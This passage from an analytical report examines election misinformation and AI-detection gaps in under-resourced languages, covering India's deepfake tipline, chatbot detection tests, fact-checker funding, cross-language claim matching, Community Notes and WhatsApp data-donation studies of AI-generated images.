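The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian organisations, worked with Meta to start the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's WhatsApp tipline, which anyone can use, on March 25, 2024, according to ThePrint. Voting in India's general election began less than a month later. In *Year of elections* (2024), Raina, who runs the unit, reported that it had reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files, mostly videos, by August 2024. A chatbot guides users through the process, and its short lessons on recognising synthetic media come in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The unit relies on 12 partner media organisations to translate and to explain what is circulating in each region.

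The unit's staff first review the file themselves. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools, and if at least three indicate manipulation, they send it to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the user. Its job is to establish how the file was made, so it attaches its partners' fact-checks of the claim.

The three-tool rule is a reasonable protection against false alarms. Suppose the unit runs five tools, each of which independently catches 60% of noisy fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. The rule would then catch 68% of the noisy fakes and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the genuine clips. But real tools are not independent. Music that confuses one will probably confuse the others, and then the rule helps much less.

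Because of the rule, the unit's published reports probably also understate how much AI-generated audio there was. Raina writes that such audio is harder to identify than video, especially when someone has mixed in noise or music. The unit would therefore be least likely to send it to the experts. Even so, during the election the unit saw fewer full deepfakes than videos with a synthetic soundtrack, and it received many crude edits with an AI voice added, so speech detection would have mattered more than face detection.

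Raina does not report a turnaround time, the share of files that remained inconclusive, or a breakdown of results by language. Consistency across languages was apparently still a problem more than a year later, when *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) described how the fact-checking organisation Factly had run a fake investment advertisement through several tools.

### Asking a chatbot

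Most people have no forensic partners to check a suspicious item, but they may well have access to a chatbot. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers first used AI tools to create false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Every tool they tried produced something convincing. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves.

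The researchers tested the chatbots again after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer free tools for detecting synthetic media and to record the origin of the images their systems generate, but the chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images. A chatbot that checked for its own company's watermark could presumably have recognised many of them, so part of the failure may be due to how companies have connected their products.

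The same chatbots did far better with text. All six refused to endorse false claims about American elections, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. Developers have had years to prepare for those claims, which circulate widely in English. A false rumour about one district in Bangladesh is much less familiar, and Suzgun and colleagues' results in Hindi suggest that chatbots would find fewer good sources on it.

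The study was set in the United States and did not compare languages. Its results for pictures probably apply elsewhere, since a fake photograph contains the same traces whatever language the user writes in. Its audio results are harder to extend, and there is no obvious reason to expect a chatbot that misses a cloned American voice to detect a cloned Bengali one more reliably.

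## Fact-checkers: their numbers, languages and automated tools

Even when software correctly identifies a voice note as synthetic, a person still has to check its claims, such as whether polling stations have moved. Few people do this work, and they publish in few languages. The *2026 census* for the Duke Reporters' Lab, an American research centre, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages (Ryan, 2026). That is only about 1% of the more than 7,000 living languages, although the 70 surely include most of the largest.

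Coverage across those 70 languages is very uneven. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025, while India has about two dozen for all its languages. A count of languages also doesn't show whether each has a full newsroom or only an occasional translation.

The number of fact-checking projects peaked at 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, and the total fell slightly again in the first half of 2026. It is still more than double the figure of ten years ago. Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a handful of projects, which matters more where there were few to begin with. New projects started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. In the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, the founder of Fact-Check Congo fled the country after threats over her reporting.

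### Less money for the same work

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers fewer organisations in more detail. The network, which holds its members to a code of principles, surveyed 141 of them in 71 countries in February 2026. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. During 2025, 38.3% cut staff and 23.4% added some, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The share publishing in more than one language rose to 60.6%, from 52.5% a year earlier, though only 35.8% did so regularly. The survey results don't list the languages, so it is unclear whether the increase came from languages with few fact-checkers, such as Quechua, or from widely covered ones, such as English.

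Meta pays outside organisations to check posts on its platforms, and many depend on the money. Nearly 160 projects took part early in 2025, about a third of all active projects, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta then ended the programme in the United States. Meta's average share of revenue among the network's members fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing funding from both companies.

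The average shares for all sources of revenue in 2025 add up to about 128%, so they cannot all be averages over the same organisations, and Meta's 34.3% is not its share of the whole field's income. Many fact-checkers do depend on Meta, since 37.7% of those who answered a separate question got more than half their revenue from it.

The effect of other cuts is harder to measure. The International Fact-Checking Network says that the end of USAID, the American government's aid agency, reduced media funding in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, but it gives no amount. Its survey has no separate category for Google, so any loss of Google's money can't be separated from changes in other income. The network awarded $30,000 each to 25 organisations in the first round of a programme meant to keep them running. That might pay a few salaries for a year in some countries, and far less in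 others.

Surveys like this one reach only network members that still exist. They leave out the worst-hit organisations and those that never joined, which probably include small volunteer groups working in small languages. They also do not measure how many rumours went unchecked. The network gave some form of support to 53.3% of the members who answered that question, so those members had a reason to stress their needs. Members' answers are good evidence of whether they hired or dismissed people, but weaker evidence of how close they are to closing.

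The cost model's figure of $400,000 a year to cover a language is invented, but it can be roughly compared with the budgets in the survey. In 2025, 36.9% of the organisations had budgets of $100,000 or less. If $100,000 paid for a small team in one language, the model's break-even point would fall from a million users to 250,000. But a small team takes longer to work through its queue, and delay quickly reduces the benefit.

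Meta's fact-checking programme was still running outside the United States in September 2026, longer than many fact-checkers had feared. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) included a forecast that Meta would phase it out worldwide by 2026. That September, Meta began testing Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. People there could sign up and write notes, but other users could not yet see the notes, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta was keeping its fact-checkers during the test.

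Meta designed the notes to replace professional checks but has given no date for the change. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged it not to treat the notes as a direct replacement. The decision matters beyond Latin America because the news agency AFP alone takes part in Meta's programme in 26 languages.

### Moderators and flagging tools

Platforms disclose little about how many moderators work in each language. One large video platform reportedly has over 15,000 moderators for English, fewer than ten for some official languages of the European Union, and none for Irish, according to figures Erdocia and Walsh cite from a webinar their project held. They do not name the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create and report on their moderation, but experts at the project's workshop said the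 risk assessments rarely separate languages. Erdocia and Walsh want the EU to require a breakdown by language, which would at least replace second-hand numbers with official ones.

Erdocia and Walsh write that internal Facebook documents showed 87% of the budget for classifying misinformation going to English-language content, but the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers* describes the 87% as the share for the United States, with 13% for the rest of the world. These are different claims, since many Americans post in Spanish and many Nigerians post in English. The documents are also several years old, so they don't show how Meta divides its money now.

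In the clearest case in Erdocia and Walsh's report, fact-checkers at The Journal, an Irish news outlet, found that the pro-Russian Pravda network had set up a news site in Irish, as part of an operation that copies its content into dozens of languages. They learned of it through informal contact with other fact-checkers, because nobody systematically monitors what circulates in Irish. The case supports the premise that an attacker can add a small language for almost nothing, but gives no sign that anyone believed the site or even read it. Nearly all Irish speakers also use English, and Erdocia and Walsh find more disinformation about the Irish language than in it.

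The Journal has also tried to reach people who speak neither English nor Irish at home. It translated explainers into Polish and gave them to Polish Saturday schools in Ireland, whose teenage pupils took them home to their parents. Erdocia and Walsh judge that the project worked, but it stopped when its funding ended.

Even where fact-checkers exist, a platform's software may not help them find posts to check. Okong'o, who used to work at AFP, collected accounts from East Africa for Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute. An Ethiopian journalist who had monitored Facebook's tool for flagging suspicious posts since 2021 said that in Amharic and Afaan Oromoo it mostly produced rumours or posts too vague to check, and rarely found disinformation about the country's conflict. Amharic has more than 57 million speakers and Afaan Oromoo more than 40 million, so a shortage of potential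 users doesn't explain the neglect.

This account comes from one person, who spoke anonymously because people had threatened him and his family. In his experience most flags were useless, which suggests that the tool's precision was low. Its recall is unknown because nobody has counted the false posts in either language. Okong'o adds that his team at AFP asked Meta for better tools for more than three years and saw no real progress. A fact-checker working in Swahili told Okong'o that she searches Facebook groups and X by hand.

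Tamar Kintsurashvili, the Georgian editor who runs MythDetector, described a similar problem to the Reuters Institute in 2024. Her staff label a false post so that software can look for similar ones. She said the software could match posts that mentioned the same politician or news outlet, but not posts that made the same argument. It saved staff time only when it worked, and they still had to go through the results themselves.

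### Matching a message with an existing fact-check

The software Kintsurashvili describes performs a version of claim matching. If it works across languages, a fact-check written in Hindi can answer a question in Telugu, and a small team does not have to start again. A typical system works in four steps:

1. If the message is a voice note, software transcribes it.
2. A multilingual model turns the text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the model to give texts with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever the language.
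3. The software compares this vector with the stored vectors of claims that fact-checkers have already answered. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. If the best score reaches a chosen threshold, the software sends the existing fact-check. Otherwise the message goes to a person.

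According to a rumour from India's 2019 election, voters whose names were missing from the list should show an identity card and demand a "challenge vote". Suppose a fact-checker has debunked the English version, its vector is (2, 1, 2), and the threshold is 0.9. These numbers are invented, and real vectors are far longer.

| New message | Vector | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rumour in Hindi | (6, 6, 7) | 0.97 | Correct match |
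| English advice to bring an identity card to the polling station | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | Correctly left for a person |
| The same rumour in Khumi | (4, 4, −2) | 0.44 | Missed |

For the Hindi message, *a*·*b* is 2×6 + 1×6 + 2×7 = 32. The vectors have lengths 3 and 11, so their cosine similarity is 32/33, or about 0.97. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would make the software send the debunking to someone who had asked about harmless advice. No sensible threshold would let the software match the Khumi message correctly, because the model has never learned Khumi and the message's vector has little to do with its meaning.

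The 0.9 threshold comes from *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (2022), a fuller version of the study of the 2019 tipline by Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues. The study used a model trained on English and six Indian languages. In an earlier test on similar messages, the model's best F1 score was 0.73 overall and 0.85 for English and Hindi, so it must have done worse in at least some of the other five languages. An Indian journalist then checked three messages from each of 559 groups that the software had formed, and in 98% of the groups all three made the same claim. This tested for wrong matches, but didn't measure how many matching messages the software had failed to group.

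Claims with similar wording can also differ in whether they are true. A message saying that a town's polling stations have moved may be false for one town and true for the next, yet the two versions would probably have almost identical vectors. A tipline that answers automatically should therefore show users the fact-checked claim along with the verdict, so that they can notice a mismatch.

Matching images is easier because it requires no knowledge of a language. The researchers reduced each image to a digital fingerprint and treated two images as the same if their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 places. Small changes, such as saving the picture in another format, barely alter the fingerprint. A new caption beside the picture doesn't alter it, so the software would also match a genuine photograph that someone had reused honestly.

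Matching software can help only if somebody has already checked the claim. Researchers compared 119 clusters of popular text messages from public WhatsApp groups with claims that Indian fact-checkers had covered in English and Hindi. Only 12 clusters matched. Some of the others were presumably greetings or opinions that nobody could check, and the software may have missed some matches. Still, even perfect matching would have found no fact-check to send for most of the popular messages.

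### What the Indian tiplines received

The 2019 tipline received 157,995 messages in four months, of which 82,676 were unique: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links. Of the 559 groups with at least five different texts, 257 contained a claim that a fact-checker could examine. People sent in the "challenge vote" rumour 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

Most claims appeared in only one language. Of the 257 groups, 203 contained messages in a single language, usually Hindi, and the other 54 (21%) contained messages in two to six. That limits how much speakers of smaller languages can gain from fact-checks in larger ones. The 21% is probably too low, because the model would have missed some matches in the languages it handles less well. The organisers also advertised the tipline mainly in Hindi and English, which accounted for 82% of the messages with claims. Telugu, Tamil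 and Marathi each made up about 2%.

The tipline received 67% of the images that people shared more than 100 times in public groups, compared with 23% of equally popular texts. About half of the images that appeared in both places reached the public groups first. But around 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline first, perhaps because people had already passed them around in smaller private groups. A tipline can therefore give early warning of the falsehoods that will spread furthest.

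Among items that appeared in both the tipline and public groups, 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the item had reached the tipline. Even a fact-check published as soon as an item reached the tipline would therefore have come too late for about six in ten image shares and two in three text shares. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 80% unless less popular images made up a large part of all shares.

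In 2019, half of all the tips about a claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. In Shahi and Hale's data from 2021, fact-checkers took an average of 2.15 days for claims in English, 2.98 in Hindi and 3.2 in Telugu. If tips came in as quickly as in 2019, most people sent theirs before a fact-check was available.

The extra day for Telugu is consistent with a protection gap, but the evidence is slight. Only 61 people sent the 110 Telugu claims, and the study's overall average of 2.92 days does not match its figures for the three languages, which imply about 2.6. Telugu also had the smallest share of claims on which fact-checkers could not reach a true or false verdict, at 57%, compared with 64% in English and 74% in Hindi. Many of the messages without a verdict were not claims, such as one asking what the capital of India was.

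None of the 451 people in the data sent checked claims to more than one fact-checker, although a few wrote in more than one language. If that is typical, people whose tipline closed would be left without a fact-checker, because they would not switch to another. Organisations would also need to share their fact-checks for claim matching to help anyone beyond their own users.

### Language models as fact-checkers

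A language model might be able to write new fact-checks, which claim matching cannot do, but most fact-checkers are wary of using one this way. In the network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI into their work, mainly for research and translation, and 36.5% complained of poor support for languages other than English. The total surveyed includes organisations that publish only in English and would have no reason to complain. GhanaFact's editor told the Reuters Institute in 2024 that the organisation would not use AI for fact-checks at all because the tools missed local nuance. A Norwegian fact-checker called ChatGPT a terrific translator, although it sometimes answered him in Danish.

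In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones but more confident. The differences in performance were greatest for languages other than English and for claims from poorer regions.

An overconfident model is dangerous in a tipline that answers automatically. Suppose the software sends a reply whenever the model's confidence score is at least 90%. If the model is right in 90% of those cases, 10 of every 100 replies will be wrong. If it is right in only 60%, 40 will be wrong, and neither the staff nor the users will get any warning. Small models are also the easiest for a group with a budget of $20,000 to afford. The models in Qazi and colleagues' test are well over a year old, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so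 the accuracy figures are out of date. A local team can check whether its own model is overconfident by testing it on a few hundred claims that the team has already fact-checked.

Suzgun and colleagues' tests in Hindi in February 2026 showed that newer models have not closed the language gap. *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* reports accuracy between 0.55 and 0.95 on tests of Arabic, depending on the task. Dialects are part of the difficulty. A verb that means "he can" in Tunisia means "he is practising astrology" in Egypt, where people use it to mock someone for making things up. A program that confused the two could mistake a plain statement for an accusation of lying.

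Results for purpose-built classifiers vary just as much. Wang and colleagues' survey of research on low-resource languages includes one classifier that sorted real from false news in Bengali with 98.71% accuracy, and another for posts mixing Swahili and English that reached an F1 score of only 0.62. The two used different datasets, so the gap is probably due to differences in the tests as much as in the languages.

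Language models may be able to learn to read neglected languages with less labelled data. Erdocia and Walsh describe experiments by Carolina Scarton of the University of Sheffield, in which a model used simple lists linking words or sentences to their equivalents in a better-resourced language. With these lists, it could classify texts in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, with usable accuracy. The method needs a dictionary instead of thousands of labelled examples, which makes it one of the more hopeful ideas for a language like Khumi.

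To check a claim, a model has to understand it, find reliable evidence, and compare the two. Knowing the language helps with the first and last steps, but evidence about a village polling station, for example, may not exist online in any language. *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* explains that someone who spreads falsehoods can fill such a gap, called a data void, before any reliable source does. A model that then searches the web will find several pages repeating the rumour and none denying it.

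A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of claims on which a reliable source has published, *r* the model's accuracy when it has such a source, and *g* its accuracy when it does not. Its overall accuracy is then:

*A* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*g*

As an invented example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has a reliable source (*r*) and 50% of the time when it has to guess without one (*g*). In a well-covered language, where 90% of claims have a reliable source (*s*), it is right about 91% of the time. In a language where only 20% do, it is right 59% of the time. Teaching it to read the second language perfectly would raise that only to 60%, while doubling the share of claims with a reliable source would raise it to 68%. Whenever sources are scarce, adding more helps more than improving the model's reading. A model could also avoid many of the errors by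 declining to answer, so overconfidence does the most harm in a data void.

In languages with few detectors and fact-checkers, the most useful fact-checking may come from a person who calls the election office and publishes the answer. Researchers who simulated contests over search results found that timing mattered, and that reliable sites could respond with fewer resources if they linked to one another. An election commission could do part of this work in advance by publishing a list of polling stations in every local language. The list would give both people and programs something to check a voice note against, though it wouldn't help with a rumour about a candidate's private life.

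### Notes written by users

Community Notes seem well suited to small languages because the unpaid volunteers who write them already know the language. The system publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. This rule protects against one faction taking over, but it requires many people to take part before any note appears.

*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that after a year and a half, Meta's system in the United States had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced just over 50,000 notes, or about one for every 28 contributors. At the same rate, a language with 1,000 contributors would get about 36 notes in 18 months, or two a month. The real number would probably be lower, since a small group may have too few people from opposing camps to approve any notes.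 Even X, whose system is older, publishes only about 10% of the notes people write.

Notes also tend to miss the posts that professionals choose to check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that notes now label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers used to, and that its system needs time. Both may be right, because users could be correcting many posts that fact-checkers would not have picked. But one of the Instagram posts without a note falsely alleged voter fraud in New York's mayoral election, and if volunteers miss a claim like that in English, they may well miss false claims about a district election in Bangladesh.

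Volunteers who write notes on X also rely on professional fact-checkers. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita found that in some periods these notes cited The Journal, a small outlet that writes mainly about Ireland, more often than almost any other fact-checking source in the world. Erdocia and Walsh take this as a sign that people outside the English-speaking world have few sources. In a language with no fact-checker, volunteers would have to do the research themselves or translate fact-checks from another language.

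Some people are also reluctant to correct their neighbours in public. *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* describes research in which both Arab and British participants overestimated how much a correction would damage a relationship, so the fear is evidently not limited to one culture. Telling people that it is exaggerated might encourage more of them to speak up. The fear may be stronger in a small language community, where a contributor is more likely to know the person who posted the rumour.

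Community notes cannot be added to a voice message forwarded in an encrypted group, because they attach only to public posts that any contributor can see. The nearest equivalent is a group member who corrects the rumour under their own name and in front of people they know, for example by replying that the polling stations have not moved.

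## What data donated from WhatsApp groups show

A tipline receives only the messages that people choose to forward, so its records cannot show how much of ordinary WhatsApp traffic is AI-made. Researchers can estimate this through data donation, in which members of private groups agree to share copies of their messages. So far, the results do not support predictions that AI deepfakes would be widespread in elections. In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) estimate that about 1.1% of the images in WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, were AI-generated around the 2024 national election. Most of those were greetings, devotional pictures or art. But the estimate covers only images, and image generators have improved a lot since then.

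### How researchers see inside an encrypted group

Any member of an encrypted chat can copy its messages. Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *WhatsApp Explorer*, describe a tool that makes copying easy, and a procedure for using it in India and Brazil:

1. A fieldworker visits a possible donor, explains the study and hands over a flyer with contact details and instructions for withdrawing.
2. If the person agrees, they scan a QR code with WhatsApp, as people do to link the app to a computer.
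3. The fieldworker's tablet lists the donor's groups. It preselects those with at least four members and 15 messages in the past two weeks, and the donor can remove any of them. Nobody can select a one-to-one chat.
4. The software uploads the last two months of messages and, if the donor agrees, collects new ones for another two months. During the upload, it replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes.
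5. On the researchers' server, other software blurs faces and number plates, and the originals are then deleted. A picture that appeared in at least five groups can stay unblurred if a researcher finds nothing personal in it.
6. Before any analysis, staff look for identifying details that the software missed, such as street signs or tattoos.

Faces are therefore still visible when a picture reaches the server, and donors have to trust the researchers with it until the software anonymizes it. The other members of the group have not consented to the donation. In a pilot in Uttar Pradesh, the median donated group had 104 members, so one person's consent typically exposed the messages of about a hundred others. To justify this, Garimella and Chauchard rely on removing identities and on an exception in European privacy law for research in the public interest.

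On average, donors in the same pilot had about 16 groups and 140 one-to-one chats each, and donated about three of the groups. The researchers therefore saw roughly 2% of each donor's conversations, though these were among the largest and busiest. If someone sent a false voice note to one person, the researchers would see it only after somebody had posted it in a large group.

Donors may also differ from people who refuse. When Garimella and Chauchard's team approached randomly chosen people in one district, fewer than 15% donated anything. More than half could not have donated, because they had no smartphone or mobile data, or hardly used WhatsApp. Young men agreed almost three times as often as people in general. The researchers then switched to quotas, with many local recruiters each finding a few donors of set ages and backgrounds. This method is cheaper but not random. Hindu and upper-caste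 donors had more large, active groups than Muslim and lower-caste donors, so they supplied more of the data.

Someone who spreads falsehoods in a group cannot keep them out of the data by refusing to take part, because any other member can donate the group's messages. A group in which everybody distrusts researchers would still be missing from the data.

### What the AI images were

For the 2024 study, 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from about 6,500 WhatsApp groups. The messages dated from March to July. Chauchard and Garimella checked a random tenth of the images, or about 210,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, picked out possible AI images, GPT-4o checked them, and people reviewed the 3,158 images that the software had flagged. The final count of AI images was about 1,470, or 0.7% of the sample,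 so the reviewers seem to have rejected slightly more than half of the flagged images.

The researchers classed 67% of the AI images as phatic, meaning that people send them to keep in touch rather than to inform anyone. Good-morning wishes and pictures of gods are typical. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, 3.1% were partisan and about 1% contained hate speech.

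Misinformation was rare, and the examples were mostly dubious health advice and flattering pictures of infrastructure. Hateful AI-generated images illustrated old and largely unchanged themes such as "Love Jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert them.

Religious groups and groups supporting Hindu nationalism or the ruling BJP contained about twice as many AI images as their share of the sample would predict. Only about 46 AI images were partisan (3.1% of 1,470). About 38 of them (84%) benefited the BJP, and some of those 38 may be copies of one another.

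Chauchard and Garimella attribute the low numbers partly to cost and effort. They say cheapfakes were easier to make and more persuasive, and that people distrusted the glossy look of AI pictures. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that crude fakes already meet most of the demand. However, a count of images cannot show why propagandists made little use of AI, and some of these reasons may have weakened as the tools became cheaper and their output less glossy.

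### Correcting for the images that software missed

The 0.7% is too low because the first filter missed some AI images. If reviewers have removed all the false alarms, the correction is simple:

true share = detected share / recall

The filter's recall depended heavily on which program made the image. It caught 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, whose pictures look more like photographs.

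| Recall | Where the figure comes from | AI share of images | AI images among 2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 0.78 | Implied by the low end of the study's interval | 0.9% | 19,000 |
| 0.64 | Implied by the study's main estimate | 1.1% | 23,000 |
| 0.49 | FLUX.1 | 1.4% | 30,000 |
| 0.39 | Implied by the high end of the interval | 1.8% | 38,000 |
| 0.10 | Invented, for a generator the filter hardly recognises | 7.0% | 147,000 |

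The right recall is an average across the generators people used, weighted by how many images came from each. If half the AI images had come from Stable Diffusion XL and half from FLUX.1, recall would be about 0.74 and the true share about 0.95%. Nobody knows the real mix on WhatsApp, so Chauchard and Garimella also searched for AI images among those the filter had discarded. This is better evidence than a test set because it uses images people actually sent.

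The 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 1.8%. With 210,000 independent images, the sampling error in the 0.7% would be less than 0.04 percentage points. Most of the interval therefore presumably reflects uncertainty about recall, which a larger sample of images would hardly reduce.

Even the corrected figure is probably a minimum, because the recall figures describe only the first filter, and GPT-4o and the human reviewers could also have rejected AI-made images. If those later steps kept 80% of them, the estimate would rise from 1.1% to about 1.4%. If the process had instead mislabeled one in every 1,000 genuine images as AI-made, the estimate would fall to about 0.9%. AI-made images would be a small share in either case.

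The correction is less reassuring about what the images contained, because it raises the total without showing the subjects of the missing images. Someone who wants to deceive people has more reason to choose a photorealistic generator than someone sending a birthday wish. Of every 1,000 images detected, 37 were political. If all of these came from FLUX.1 and all the others from Stable Diffusion XL, dividing by the detection rates of 0.49 and 0.98 would give about 76 political images and 983 others. The political share would then be 7.1% instead of 3.7%, but AI-generated political images would still be only about one in 1,900 of all the images people sent.

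### Whether AI images spread further

AI images were less likely than other images to carry WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, which the app adds to a message after a chain of at least five forwards. This is only indirect evidence against the prediction that AI-made falsehoods spread further than other falsehoods, because most of the AI images were not falsehoods.

Chauchard and Garimella suggest that the synthetic look put people off, but the subjects of the images may explain part of the difference. Nemani and Garimella analysed data from what appears to be the same donation drive in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, although they count 3,127 participants and 4,818 groups. Only 0.67% of the greeting images in their data had gone viral, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of images about violence. A set of pictures made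 up mostly of greetings would therefore spread less than average even if nobody could tell they were AI-made. To isolate the effect of the synthetic look, researchers would have to compare AI and ordinary images on the same subject.

### How common other falsehoods are

WhatsApp groups can carry many falsehoods even when few are AI-generated. The earlier tipline example used an estimate that up to 13% of images were false or misleading. It comes from *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020), which studied public political groups before India's 2019 election. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2022) looked at private groups run by party workers, mainly from the BJP, in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers asked 1,547 workers about the groups they managed, and 533 (34%) added the researchers to one. Some workers may have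 withheld their worst groups, but ordinary members, who wrote most of the messages, did not know researchers were watching.

Other studies have looked only at viral messages. *Generative AI and Political Discourse* (Garimella) used data from about 400 donors from three Indian villages in 2023. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) drew on about two million messages. Tech Policy Press describes a study of 500 people in Uttar Pradesh that is probably the same one. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 men in a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand, 74 Indonesian university students and 75 Colombians.

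| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Eckles | Images in public political groups, India | About 13% known misinformation |
| Chauchard and Garimella, 2022 | About 40,000 images in party-run groups, India | A few percent misinformation or hate |
| Garimella | About 2,000 viral items, India | Fewer than 12 AI-made |
| Study described by Tech Policy Press | 1,858 viral messages, India | 1% with AI content |
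| Garimella and colleagues | 604 viral messages, India | 26% misinformation |
| Garimella and colleagues | 177 viral messages, Indonesia | 30.5% misinformation |
| Garimella and colleagues | 610 viral messages, Colombia | 10.5% misinformation |
| Chauchard and Garimella, 2026 | About 210,000 images of all kinds, India | About 1.1% AI-made after correction |

The 26% from Jharkhand is a share of viral messages, which make up only about 1% of messages in the Uttar Pradesh data. If viral messages were equally rare in Jharkhand, viral misinformation would be about 0.26% of all messages in the groups there. By the study's main estimate, explicitly political AI images were about 0.04% of images and 0.016% of all messages in Uttar Pradesh. Very roughly, then, viral misinformation of every kind was about 17 times as common as political AI images, misleading or not. The Jharkhand sample is tiny and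 comes from an area with a history of mob violence, so the true ratio could be quite different, but political AI images would have to be far more common than estimated to match viral misinformation.

The few AI items that went viral in 2023 were often more misleading or hateful than the typical AI image of 2024. Some images passed off a futuristic railway station as a new one in the Indian city of Ayodhya. Another was presented as showing the Israeli army in Gaza, and a video showed a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. There were fewer than a dozen of these items, so they are only weak evidence that misleading AI images spread further than harmless ones. Old methods were clearly enough for a large campaign. Garimella (2026), in *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India*, found substantial, orchestrated hate speech and misinformation about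 the war, and the 2023 data include many real pictures from Syria recaptioned as Gaza.

In their comparison of three countries, Garimella and colleagues also found little sign that group members correct misleading posts. Among 275 such posts, they found only one active rebuttal in the Indian and Indonesian groups. They found no fact-checks circulating in any of the three countries, although professional fact-checkers had already debunked many of the claims. Someone may have replied in a private message, which the researchers could not see. Speakers of Khumi have no fact-checkers, so they would depend even more on neighbours to correct false claims.

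### Video, voice notes and newer tools

Images are a poor guide to other content on WhatsApp. In Nemani and Garimella's data, 10.3% of political videos had gone viral, about seven times the rate for political images. Among health messages, 8.9% of videos and 1.2% of images had gone viral. Nearly half of the viral misinformation in India, Indonesia and Colombia was video. Chauchard and Garimella therefore measured AI content in images, which include many greetings, and left out video, the form in which political messages spread most.

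Nemani and Garimella included video, but they studied the items' subjects and spread, not whether AI had made them. Their results also show that models can't simply be asked to count falsehoods, because the models' F1 score for misleading claims was only 26 out of 100, compared with 67 for recognising political content. A technique that compensates for rare categories raised the score for misleading claims to 54, but rewriting the prompts using about 5,000 labelled examples per task did not help. The models did better on viral messages than on ordinary ones, so a test on viral messages alone would make them look more reliable than they are.

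The annotators Nemani and Garimella hired from the areas where the donors lived also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.3 and 0.5 in most categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some treated messages that the researchers considered clearly false or hateful as ordinary politics. A finding that misinformation is "rare" therefore depends partly on who judges the messages.

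Voice notes remain the biggest gap. Garimella looked for AI in audio and video as well as in images and text, but only in viral messages from 2023, when voice cloning was less developed. He found no AI-written text. He suggests that Hindi text generation may have been immature or that such text may be too hard to recognise, and the reading tests with Arabic tweets make the second explanation quite believable. ThePrint reported that the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline took audio and video but excluded images. Its records therefore cover the missing media, but they can't fill the gap because nobody knows how many voice notes people received and did not forward.

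The pilots also suggest that a result from India may not apply to countries where people send more voice messages than text. Brazilian donors sent a larger share of audio and video than Indian donors, who favoured images. In Mali, most WhatsApp conversations are said to be voice messages, which a count of images would miss.

Hindi is another reason for caution, because it has far more digital text than most Indian languages. This difference matters little for images, since an image generator needs very little knowledge of the viewer's language to draw a god or a railway station. The scarcity of AI images in Uttar Pradesh is therefore not evidence that weak language models hold attackers back, and similar pictures could circulate among Khumi speakers. Donated data have so far provided almost no evidence on whether weak models limit AI-generated text and speech, where the language does matter.

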